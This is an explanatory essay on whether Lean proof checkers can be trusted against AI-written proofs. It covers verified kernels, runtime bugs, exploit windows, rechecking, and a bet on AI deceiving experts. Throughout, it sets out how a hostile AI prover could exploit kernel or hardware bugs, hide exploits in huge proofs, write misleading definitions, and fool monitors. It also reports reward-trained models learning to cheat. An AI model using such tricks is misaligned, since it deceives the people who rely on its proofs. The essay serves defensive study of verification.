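The correctness proof for Candle, a version of HOL Light, covers its machine code, a lower level than con-leche's proof reaches. Oskar Abrahamsson, Magnus Myreen, Ramana Kumar and Thomas Sewell published Candle in 2022, four years before Kumar published the false disproof of Collatz. They built it with CakeML, a programming language whose compiler has a machine-checked proof of correctness, and proved in HOL4 that every theorem Candle's machine code produces is true under HOL's semantics.

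Candle's users don't have to trust an unverified compiler or runtime. They still have to trust the processor, its formal description, a set-theoretic assumption like con-leche's, and HOL4, which checked the proof. HOL Light's tiny kernel made the project much more manageable than it would be for Lean or Rocq.

MetaRocq, formerly MetaCoq, includes a checker for the core of Rocq's logic, written and verified in Rocq. Its main theorem is that the checker accepts exactly what a formal specification of the rules allows. The proof assumes that computation under those rules always terminates, which Gödel's theorem prevents Rocq from proving about its own full logic. It doesn't prove that the rules are consistent. MetaRocq's developers describe this approach as replacing a trusted code base with a trusted theory base.

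The published checker left out the module system and template polymorphism, and its proof assumed that the guard condition was correct. People had already found critical bugs in all three. A user can avoid the first two by refusing files that use them, but the proof gives no protection against a mistake in the guard condition.

Like MetaRocq's verification, lean4lean's aims to show that a checker follows a formal specification of the logic. Carneiro is also formalizing the argument that the logic is consistent. In August that argument didn't yet cover inductive types, where the Collatz bug was. In October de Moura expected the verification to take a few more months. The work would be valuable even with con-leche available, because it may reveal more bugs that lean4lean shares with the official kernel, whereas con-leche can be correct even if the official kernel is wrong.

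### Who checks the checker's proof?

The official kernel checked con-leche's consistency proof, but Lean's developers had fixed eight soundness bugs a few months earlier. If the official kernel still has one, it might have accepted a faulty proof. Claude could have come across such a bug while trying to finish the proof, much as DeepSeek's prover came across the `apply?` bug, and a hostile AI could have used one deliberately.

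This circularity is less damaging than it sounds, because the proof is a fixed file that people can recheck with other programs. One of the Arena's test files, also called con-leche, appears to contain the kernel's own development. Of the 36 entries, 27 accept it, including 23 outside con-leche's family. If the file includes the consistency proof, a flaw in that proof would mean that all 23 had wrongly accepted it, though they are far from independent of one another. Con-leche also accepts the file, but this is no evidence by itself, since an unsound kernel could accept a false proof of its own soundness.

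Verifying a Lean kernel in a different proof assistant would avoid the circularity more cleanly. Bresolin and Mamino suggest formalizing Carneiro's model in Isabelle/ZF, a version of Isabelle based on set theory, though they don't expect this to be easy. It would yield a Lean kernel verified outside Lean, and a way to turn Lean proofs about arithmetic into set-theoretic proofs that Isabelle can check.

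AI authorship matters more for the theorem's statement than for the individual steps of the proof. A sound kernel will reject an invalid step whoever wrote it, but it can't check whether the formal definition of a model matches what people mean by one. A hostile AI could define models so loosely that every environment has one, and then give a valid proof. An expert in logic therefore has to read the theorem and the definitions it depends on. This is much less work than reading the whole proof, but no additional checker can do it.

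### Does a proof remove a whole class of bugs?

De Moura says that con-leche's approach eliminates programming mistakes in the kernel's implementation. The eight soundness bugs of July and August 2026 are a rough test of this claim. One was in the runtime, so a proof about source code would not have excluded it. The release notes don't describe the module system bug, so it is hard to judge whether such a proof would have excluded that one. The other six were mistakes in the kernel's own checks that let it accept a proof of False. No program with con-leche's theorem could contain such a mistake, provided the theorem is right and the compiled program behaves as its source code specifies.

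A project involving Linux gives a better test, because researchers compared a verified checker with the unverified one it was meant to replace. Linux can run small programs inside its kernel, in a format called eBPF. It must first establish that each program is safe, but its automatic analysis rejects some safe programs. When that happens, a research system called BCF lets the user supply a proof, called a certificate, that the suspected error can't happen. A checker written in about 5,000 lines of C, roughly the size of nanoda, decides whether to accept the certificate.

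Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (*Keel*, 2026) found 13 previously unknown bugs in BCF's checker while formalizing it. Some of its algebraic rules were wrong. For some kinds of proof step, it read the premises but accepted any conclusion the user supplied. Other bugs made it access memory out of bounds. Cai and colleagues forged certificates that the checker accepted, which could have let an unsafe program past a safety check.

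They also show a 33-step certificate for a safe program that includes a kind of step BCF's checker didn't check. An honest user would never have noticed the gap, because the program was safe.

Their replacement, Keel, is specified as a Lean program, and a proof shows that this program accepts a certificate only if the suspected error is impossible. A second proof, 52,398 lines long, shows that a version written in a small subset of C follows the specification without misusing memory. A third shows that its running time and memory use grow at most in proportion to the size of the input. Claude Code and Gemini 4 Argon helped write the programs and proofs.

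Cai and colleagues compared the two checkers on 1,891 existing certificates and about 64 million generated by fuzzing. Keel rejected every unsound certificate, including the forgeries that BCF's checker had accepted. It accepted all the existing certificates that BCF accepted, and another 16 valid ones that BCF had rejected. Inside Linux, it was 1.3 times as fast overall.

The comparison supports de Moura's claim and shows another benefit of verification. Unlike a fuzzer, someone trying to prove a checker correct has to justify every step, even those that ordinary inputs would rarely reach. Cai and colleagues confirmed some of the bugs through failed proofs and others through certificates, fuzzing or reading the code.

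Keel's users still have to trust the part of Linux that works out what the certificate must prove, the formal descriptions of C and of Linux's functions, the program that prints the final C code, and the C compiler.

### Real faults beneath a correct program

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 attack on lean-zip, a compression program that AI agents had written and verified in Lean. The researcher removed the theorems and documentation so that knowing the code was verified wouldn't discourage Claude, the attacking agent. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and tried more than 105 million inputs.

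It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it crashed the unverified code that reads ZIP archives and found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime. To create an array, the runtime added 24 bytes of overhead to the requested size without checking that the total fitted in 64 bits. For a nearly maximal request, the total wrapped around to a small number, so the runtime reserved about 23 bytes but allowed far more data to be written there. Every version of Lean 4 up to that date had this bug.

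An export file probably could not have triggered this fault by itself. The size that caused it was the amount of data requested when reading a file. A checker normally sets that amount itself, whereas lean-zip's archive reader used a size given in the archive without checking it. A metaprogram could have made such a request directly, but Comparator doesn't run metaprograms in the same process as the kernel.

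The string-slicing bug behind Trail of Bits's mock proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was a mismatch between two versions of one function. When asked for a one-byte piece of a string at an enormous position, the definition in Lean's logic returns an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole string. The mock proof combined the two results to show that an empty string equals a non-empty one. According to Trail of Bits, Lean's developers fixed the memory problem about three hours after the report but took five days to fix the mismatch.

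A proof file could not have exploited this bug without a careful user noticing, because the mock proof used `native_decide` and so listed an extra axiom. Con-leche's theorem does not rule out bugs like this, since a proof about a Lean program uses the logical definition of each function and would have remained valid while the compiled program did something else. There is no evidence that con-leche ever took such a slice. If it had, at a position the prover could choose, its correctness proof would not have helped.

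The reference-counter overflow that Lean's developers fixed in August is the clearest example of a runtime fault that a proof file alone could probably have triggered. Con-leche would probably have been vulnerable if it had used the old runtime, but Con-ron would not have been, because Rust doesn't use Lean's counter.

Hardware can fail too. Some of Intel's Pentium processors from the early 1990s gave wrong answers for certain floating-point divisions, an operation a proof kernel doesn't need. In 2021 engineers at Google reported finding a few processor cores per several thousand machines that sometimes miscalculated without warning. Stray radiation can also change a bit in memory.

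An attacker may be able to exploit random memory errors. In 2003, Sudhakar Govindavajhala and Andrew Appel wrote a Java program that obeyed Java's safety rules but filled the computer's memory with carefully arranged data. When a random bit flipped, the program could take control of the Java virtual machine about 70% of the time. They heated the memory chips with a lamp to produce errors sooner. A hostile prover might similarly write a long proof that fills a checker's memory with data arranged so that a flipped bit would make the checker accept an invalid proof.

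A proof file cannot cause ordinary random memory errors, so a prover relying on them would need the flip to happen by chance each time somebody rechecked the proof on another computer. In an attack called Rowhammer, however, a program flips bits by repeatedly accessing nearby memory. To use this attack, a proof file would have to make the checker access memory in the right pattern, which nobody is known to have achieved. Error-correcting memory makes both approaches harder.

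| Fault | Could a proof file alone trigger it? |
|---|---|
| Runtime buffer overflow, April 2026 | Probably not |
| String slicing, fixed in September 2026 | Not without an extra axiom that Comparator rejects |
| Reference-counter overflow, fixed in August 2026 | Probably, with enough memory |
| Random hardware error | No, but it might exploit one |
| Rowhammer | Possible in principle, but not demonstrated |

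### What kernel bugs suggest about this layer

The bugs people found in kernels are a poor guide to the number of faults in the software and hardware that kernels run on. Rocq's developers recorded mistakes in their own software, but not every fault in the OCaml compiler, the operating system or the processor. Those components also contain far more code than a kernel, so the argument that a few thousand lines can contain only a limited number of bugs doesn't apply to them.

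The older bugs are a more useful guide to what kind of mistake to look for. Rocq's bytecode machine had room for 256 constructor labels and didn't check whether a type needed more. Lean's runtime had much the same flaw in how it handled the size of an array and its reference counter. Like Lean's multiplication bug of 2022 and the miscompiled expression of 2025, the string-slicing bug involved fast code that didn't match a logical definition. Someone who knew this history could have tested the runtime for values too large for the space allotted and for fast functions that didn't match their definitions, but could not have predicted which functions would fail.

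Verified kernels make this layer a more attractive target, since a prover can no longer rely on mistakes in the checking algorithm. In Lean 4.35.0, the command `lake check --paranoid` runs the official kernel and all four additional kernels. It also runs a version of the official kernel with a hardened memory allocator, which is meant to stop the program when it detects corrupted memory rather than let it give a wrong answer. This should help with faults like the counter overflow, but not with compiled code that returns a wrong result without corrupting memory.

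De Moura also wants to verify parts of Lean's compiler. AI may greatly reduce the effort required. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 helped produce a 7,800-line proof for CertiRocq, a verified compiler for Rocq programs, in about 96 hours. A comparable proof had taken its author several months by hand.

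## How long an exploit would stay usable

Even a prover that can defeat every checker in use could exploit their flaws for only a limited time. The flaws stay secret until someone else finds one. Developers then have to fix it, and the exploit remains usable until every user has installed the fix and rechecked the proofs they accepted earlier. Lean's developers have fixed flaws within hours of a report in the best cases, but they have much less control over how long a flaw stays secret or how quickly users catch up.

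### The secret period

VulnCheck lists every stable version of Lean 4 before 4.32.2 as containing the bug behind the false disproof of Collatz. One of those versions, 4.9.0, came out in July 2024, according to a participant in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025). A prover could therefore have used the bug for two years before anyone reported it.

A prover would usually find a bug some time after it entered the code, but the bug's age is little help in predicting how much longer it will stay hidden. Suppose other people find bugs at a steady rate and any given bug has even odds of lasting three years, roughly the median for Rocq. A bug that has gone unnoticed for a decade then still has even odds of lasting another three. Its real chances are probably better, because a bug that survives a decade is likely to be harder to find than most.

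Extra checkers shorten the secret period if the exploit needs a different bug in each, because fixing any one bug protects people who run all the checkers. With two such bugs, the time to even odds falls from three years to 18 months, and with five, to about seven months. Kumar's Collatz disproof, for example, no longer worked against an up-to-date nanoda by the time he published it. An exploit based on one mistake that all the checkers share doesn't have this weakness.

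AI searches like those of summer 2026 presumably shorten these times a great deal. But a superhuman prover would rely on the bugs that weaker searchers are least likely to find. It can also keep spare exploits. If it has three unrelated exploits, each with a 25% chance of staying secret for a year, there is a 58% chance that at least one will.

Each use of an exploit risks exposing it, because the prover has to hand over the false proof. Gopinathan traced the Collatz disproof to a kernel bug three days after Kumar published it. But a disproof of a famous conjecture invites suspicion, and Kumar posted his in public. A false proof of something everybody already believes, such as a technical lemma or the safety of a program, might attract no attention.

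### What a one-hour fix achieves

The dates for the Collatz bug show how differently the periods behaved:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 21 July | Nanoda's author fixes the bug that the exploit needed in nanoda |
| 25 July | Kumar publishes the disproof |
| 28 July | Gopinathan reports the kernel bug, de Moura's team has a fix an hour later, and Lean 4.32.2 comes out |
| 2 August | Brossard warns a security mailing list |
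| 10 August | Lean 4.33.0 comes out with more kernel fixes, and VulnCheck reserves a number for the bug in the public catalogue of security flaws |
| 20 August | The catalogue entry appears |

Kumar ended the secret period himself, which a hostile prover would not have done. Suppose instead that a prover finds an exploit on 1 January and keeps quiet, and that somebody else finds the same bug on 1 July. The developers fix it within an hour and release the fix that day. One user waits for the catalogue entry, which takes 23 days, as it did in August, and then updates and rechecks everything. For that user, the window lasts 204 days. Changing one period at a time gives:

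| Scenario | Length of window |
|---|---|
| The fix takes a week | 211 days |
| The fix takes an hour | 204 days |
| The fix takes an hour and the user updates the next day | 182 days |
| The fix takes an hour and somebody finds the bug by 1 April, but the user still waits 23 days | 113 days |

Finding the bug three months earlier shortens the time an exploit stays usable by almost half, while cutting the repair time from a week to an hour shortens it by about 3%.

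A fast fix matters more when the report is public, because anyone can copy the exploit before the fix is released. Brossard noted that Lean's developers had not turned on private reporting of security flaws, and Gopinathan's report was public from the start. Brossard then published a ready-made demonstration that proved 0 = 1. So even after a fix is released, many more people can attack a user who hasn't updated, although that user can install the fix.

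### Why users stay on old versions

In June, Lean's developers counted more than 250,000 installations and more than 9,000 GitHub projects that depend on Lean. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many use outdated versions, but individual cases suggest that users normally take months to upgrade. DeepSeek was still using version 4.9.0 in April 2025. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released in November 2026, used version 4.33.1, although 4.36.0 was already available.

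Version 4.33.1 lacked the fix for the string-slicing bug that Trail of Bits had made public ten weeks earlier. The missing fix didn't affect the Riemann proof, which uses only the three standard axioms. But if the most closely watched proof in mathematics can be three releases behind, a private project could easily be further behind.

Updating can be a lot of work. Lean 4.32.2 fixed the Collatz bug and changed nothing else, but Lean 4.33.0, which fixed the universe-level bug that also worked against Comparator, included about 200 other changes. The Lean Language Reference warns that one of these, a stricter default for how tactics compare types, can stop tactics in existing proofs from working. Version numbers can also mislead. VulnCheck lists the test version 4.33.0-rc1 as vulnerable to the Collatz bug, even though its number is higher than 4.32.2.

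Users can avoid most of this work by updating only the checker. Sutherland checked the Riemann proof with con-leche, one of the verified kernels, which he had built with Lean 4.36.0. It read the export file from 4.33.1 without difficulty. But he had to build another copy of Lean4lean, because the one that came with 4.36.0 couldn't read the older version's core library.

Some users had little protection even with the latest version. Running nanoda in Comparator is optional, and in July the sample configuration in Lean's documentation had it switched off. Anyone who copied that configuration was using only the official kernel, even if they reported that a proof had passed Comparator. De Moura concluded from the Collatz case that people who rely on two checkers need current versions of both.

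### A false proof leaves evidence

A proof that exploits a checker has to contain the exploit, so a recipient who keeps the file also keeps the evidence. After each repair, people can run the improved checker on every proof they have accepted.

Sutherland published the Riemann export with its hash, a long number that would change if anyone altered the file. Someone who wants to recheck the proof in ten years can use the hash to confirm that they have the same 61.6 GB of data. Brossard recommended that organizations recheck their proofs if they had used Lean for security-critical work before the Collatz fix.

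Rechecking can't reverse decisions that people made because of the proof. A company may have shipped the software, or a bounty site may have paid a reward. Brossard was worried about certification, since the highest level of one international standard for security products requires a mathematical proof that the product matches its specification. If someone discovers a year later that the proof is false, an attacker may have had unauthorized access to the product for most of that year.

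Training has the same problem. DeepSeek could recheck its prover's old answers, but by then the false ones had already earned rewards and changed the model. Removing that influence would mean retraining from an earlier copy.

The prospect of a later recheck deters only a prover that would lose something by being exposed. A prover has to fool every future checker if it wants a false theorem to stay accepted, but only this week's checker if it wants a program installed next week.

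Someone also has to recheck existing proofs after a kernel is fixed. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who writes the blog Xena, pointed out in November that nobody had systematically run the basic tests on many of them. He had no reason to think any would fail. But if volunteers haven't checked these proofs once, they are unlikely to recheck them after every kernel fix.

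### The bet on 48 hours

In September 2026 Max and Thomas bet $256, to go to a charity of the winner's choice, on whether an AI-generated Lean proof would deceive experts within a year. Max wins if someone publishes such a proof, it passes Comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers examine and discuss it, and it takes at least 48 hours for anyone to discover that it is flawed. The flaw can be a bug anywhere in Lean or a formal statement that subtly fails to match the intended claim.

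Including faulty statements makes the bet easier for Max to win. An example from Buzzard shows how hard they can be to rule out. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of all finite groups. To be sure what the theorem says, a reader would have to go through about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it. That evidence would be nearly worthless if the prover were hostile and had written the definitions itself.

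The terms also favour Thomas because a flaw counts only if somebody discovers it. A deception that went undiscovered until after the deadline would look the same as a win for him.

Max's main argument is that AI companies have strong financial reasons to use theorem proving for reinforcement learning, since a computer can grade the answers, and that models trained this way have consistently learned to cheat. He argues that a model that has learned to fool both a kernel and the company's monitoring can probably fool many human readers too. He also learned from working in applied cybersecurity not to expect any system to be completely secure, and cites Rowhammer as an attack that broke assumptions people hadn't thought to question. He also doubts that reviewers will see through deliberately confusing code, and expects AI reviewers to be vulnerable to text written to mislead them.

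Thomas, who writes and reviews metaprograms for Mathlib, is betting that experts will see through any such proof in time. The malformed definition in the Collatz disproof, for instance, got past the kernel, but Lean's elaborator rejects it when someone writes it out as ordinary source code and feeds it back in. Displaying it in Lean's editor also causes an error. Experts could automate the elaborator test, running it on every declaration in a proof and looking at the ones that fail.

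Thomas also argues that an attacker has few places to hide an exploit. Code that changes how Lean reads a file has to call certain unusual functions, which a text search can often find. An attack on the kernel has to pass through the export file, which experts can load into a fresh copy of Lean and examine with their own tools. A more capable model doesn't have more places to hide an exploit, because Lean is a finite system and its community collectively understands nearly all of it.

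He thinks experts would easily find a small exploit in a small proof, but he concedes that finding one in a huge proof is "a completely different story", since language models can write 100 million lines without difficulty.

The Collatz disproof came before the bet, but it is a useful test of the bet's terms. An AI had helped write it, it could pass Comparator, and it took three days for anyone to trace the fault. Max doesn't think it would have counted, because anyone who reviewed the proof, including Claude, could tell that it was a cheat. Recognizing a cheat can take much less time than finding the bug it uses, and the bet depends only on recognizing the cheat.

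By early December 2026, no known proof had met the terms of the bet, which runs until September 2027. Breitner wrote on 3 December that he had seen only publicity stunts, staged to look as if an AI agent had sneakily exploited Lean. This is mildly good news for Thomas, but the bet was less than three months old.

### Checking 13 million lines

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that Claude's agents worked on the theorem from 7 to 17 August. Four days after they finished, Lean's developers released fixes for three more soundness bugs, including the projection bug that had also affected nanoda. A successful check on 17 August would therefore have been weaker evidence than the same check a week later.

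Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Lean accepted the proof, that it used only the three standard axioms, and that a comparator matched its statement to Mathlib's. Buzzard, who has a grant to formalize the theorem himself, rechecked the proof before the announcement on 4 September. His computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory. He reports in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that the 13.4 million lines took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib, and that the proof passed Comparator.

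Buzzard mentions neither a second kernel nor the version of Lean he used. If he ran Comparator without nanoda, his result depends on the official kernel alone. He also ran Comparator on a machine owned by the company whose AI had written the proof. Nothing suggests that this caused a problem, but someone who suspected the prover would want to use a different machine.

Fermat's Last Theorem is a poor test of the bet because mathematicians already knew it was true. Buzzard was already 99.9% sure of the existing proof. If Claude had used a kernel bug to skip a difficult step, the conclusion would still have been correct, and nobody would have had a reason to look for the gap.

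### Checking 17 million lines

Nobody knew in advance whether the Riemann hypothesis was true. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge released only the Lean code, explaining that written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages. Reading that much at 50 pages a day would take almost 14 years.

Sutherland's record for 20 November, the day of the release, shows how far the checkers had got by 22:05 UTC:

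| Checker | Input | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | 175,187 compiled files, one by one | Accepts | Finished about 18:17 |
| nanoda | Full export | Accepts | 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| con-leche, newest version | Full export | Accepts | 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | Compiled files, one by one | Accepts | Finished about 21:55 |
| con-leche and con-ron, as shipped with Lean 4.36.0 | Full export | Decline | – |
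| Official kernel | Full export | Still running | One thread only |

By the following afternoon the official kernel had finished, con-ron had also accepted the export, and the Lean community had announced that it had "full confidence" in the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo in which the official kernel and nanoda also accepted everything.

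The announcement came well within 48 hours, so if a false proof had passed all these programs' checks, the community would have approved it before the bet's deadline for discovery. Thomas's case relies on experts probing a suspicious proof from many angles, whereas the announcement rests mostly on a vetted statement and automatic checks that the proof had passed. People also inspected the source, and Rubinstein scanned all of it for anything that could introduce an unproved assumption. But if every checker accepts a proof, experts have less reason to begin the investigation Thomas is counting on.

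The checkers were much stronger than when Kumar published his disproof in July. The two verified kernels did not exist then, and Rute had described Comparator in December 2025 as at best a beta version that perhaps nobody used. A prover would have needed much more than the two bugs in the Collatz case to get a false proof past all the programs that ran on the Riemann export.

### When proofs get longer still

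In October de Moura wrote that the current approach to external checkers "does not scale to developments of this size". He listed the 13-million-line Fermat proof, a project of more than 50 million lines on a theorem in information theory, and proposals for libraries of more than a billion lines. A month later nanoda checked 17 million lines in under half an hour. But repeating the full set of checks takes about 100 GB of memory, according to Sutherland's instructions, and the official kernel took many hours because it can't divide the work among several threads.

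If file size, checking time and memory use grow in proportion to a proof's length, a billion lines would produce an export file of about 3.6 terabytes. On the same machine, nanoda would take 27 hours to check it and con-leche just over 3, which is still manageable. Memory is a bigger problem. Con-leche needed about 50 GB for the Riemann proof, so it would need about 3 terabytes for a billion lines, and few volunteers have access to a computer with that much memory. As proofs grow, fewer people can therefore check them for themselves, and it becomes less likely that somebody will recheck an old proof after a fix.

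De Moura's team is working on binary export files, which are more compact than text, and on incremental checking, in which a checker processes only what has changed since the last run. Both could create new opportunities for a hostile prover. If a checker skips a declaration because an earlier version of the checker accepted it, a false proof accepted before a fix can remain accepted after it. To prevent this, the system has to discard its stored results and recheck everything whenever developers fix a soundness bug. Binary files are also harder for people to inspect. Exporting proofs as text blocked Hanson's malformed number, so a binary format would have to rule out such objects in some other way.

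### Searching for rare constructions

The Fermat proof is 13 million lines long, too many for a person to read, but a computer can pick out the unusual ones. Buzzard asked an AI agent to flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. The agent returned about 100 lines, which a person can read in a few minutes.

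This is a sensible way to look for metaprograms like the one in the Collatz exploit, but it could miss some. Lean users write metaprograms as definitions, and a proof can contain a tactic that runs arbitrary code, so an attacker could try to keep all of the exploit's code in lines that look ordinary. The agent doing the search might also overlook a line or be misled by it.

Searching the export file is safer, because it contains only what the kernels read. The checkers did some of this searching by accident with the Riemann proof. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36.0 declined the proof because they didn't support one of its inductive types, a reflexive type, in which a constructor takes a function that returns members of the type. Lean4lean reached its default step limit in five of the 175,187 files, and all five required heavy calculations. The type and the five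 files were harmless. A newer con-leche supports the type, and lean4lean accepted the files once Sutherland raised the limit. But out of about 1.5 million declarations, the programs had picked out a few that an expert could examine by hand, and past kernel bugs suggest that unusual types and heavy calculations are good places to look.

The same method can search for the ingredients of known exploits, such as phantom parameters in nested types. It works less well for ingredients that also occur by chance, such as the hash collisions used in several of the summer's exploits. If the hashes have 32 bits, a file with ten million different terms would contain about 11,600 colliding pairs by chance, so an exploit that needed only one would be hard to spot. A file with 100,000 terms would contain only about one, so the search is practical for short proofs.

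### Would a shorter proof expose an exploit?

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of the Riemann proof that proves the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein ran it through the official kernel, a hardened version of that kernel, nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. All six accepted it, and the whole run took five hours. Source length is a poor guide to how much work the kernels do, because one line can call a tactic that generates an enormous proof term, and the proof still depends on a large part of Mathlib.

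Shortening a proof is a surprisingly good test for kernel exploits. A proof that relies on a proof of False can usually be cut down to the exploit plus one line, much as Gopinathan did with the Collatz disproof. If the Riemann proof had depended on a similar exploit, someone shortening it as far as possible might have ended up with a few hundred lines unrelated to prime numbers.

The proof's remaining length of 76,000 lines is therefore some evidence that it contains no such trick. The evidence would be stronger if the people shortening it had been looking for one. They may have simplified each part of the original argument, which would have left a well-hidden exploit in place. Claude also worked on both versions, and a hostile model could have kept the exploit and enough of the surrounding mathematics to make the proof look legitimate. A competing company's model would be better for this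 test, especially if its developers rewarded it for finding the shortest proof by any means.

A shorter proof is also easier for people to read. At 50 lines a page, the compact version would fill about 1,500 pages, which a group of specialists could read. Rubinstein has begun writing up the argument in the style of ordinary number theory, with help from three AI systems. His draft of 22 November has 265 pages and reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen statements that it doesn't yet prove outright. Mathematicians could check a finished version without relying on any kernel.
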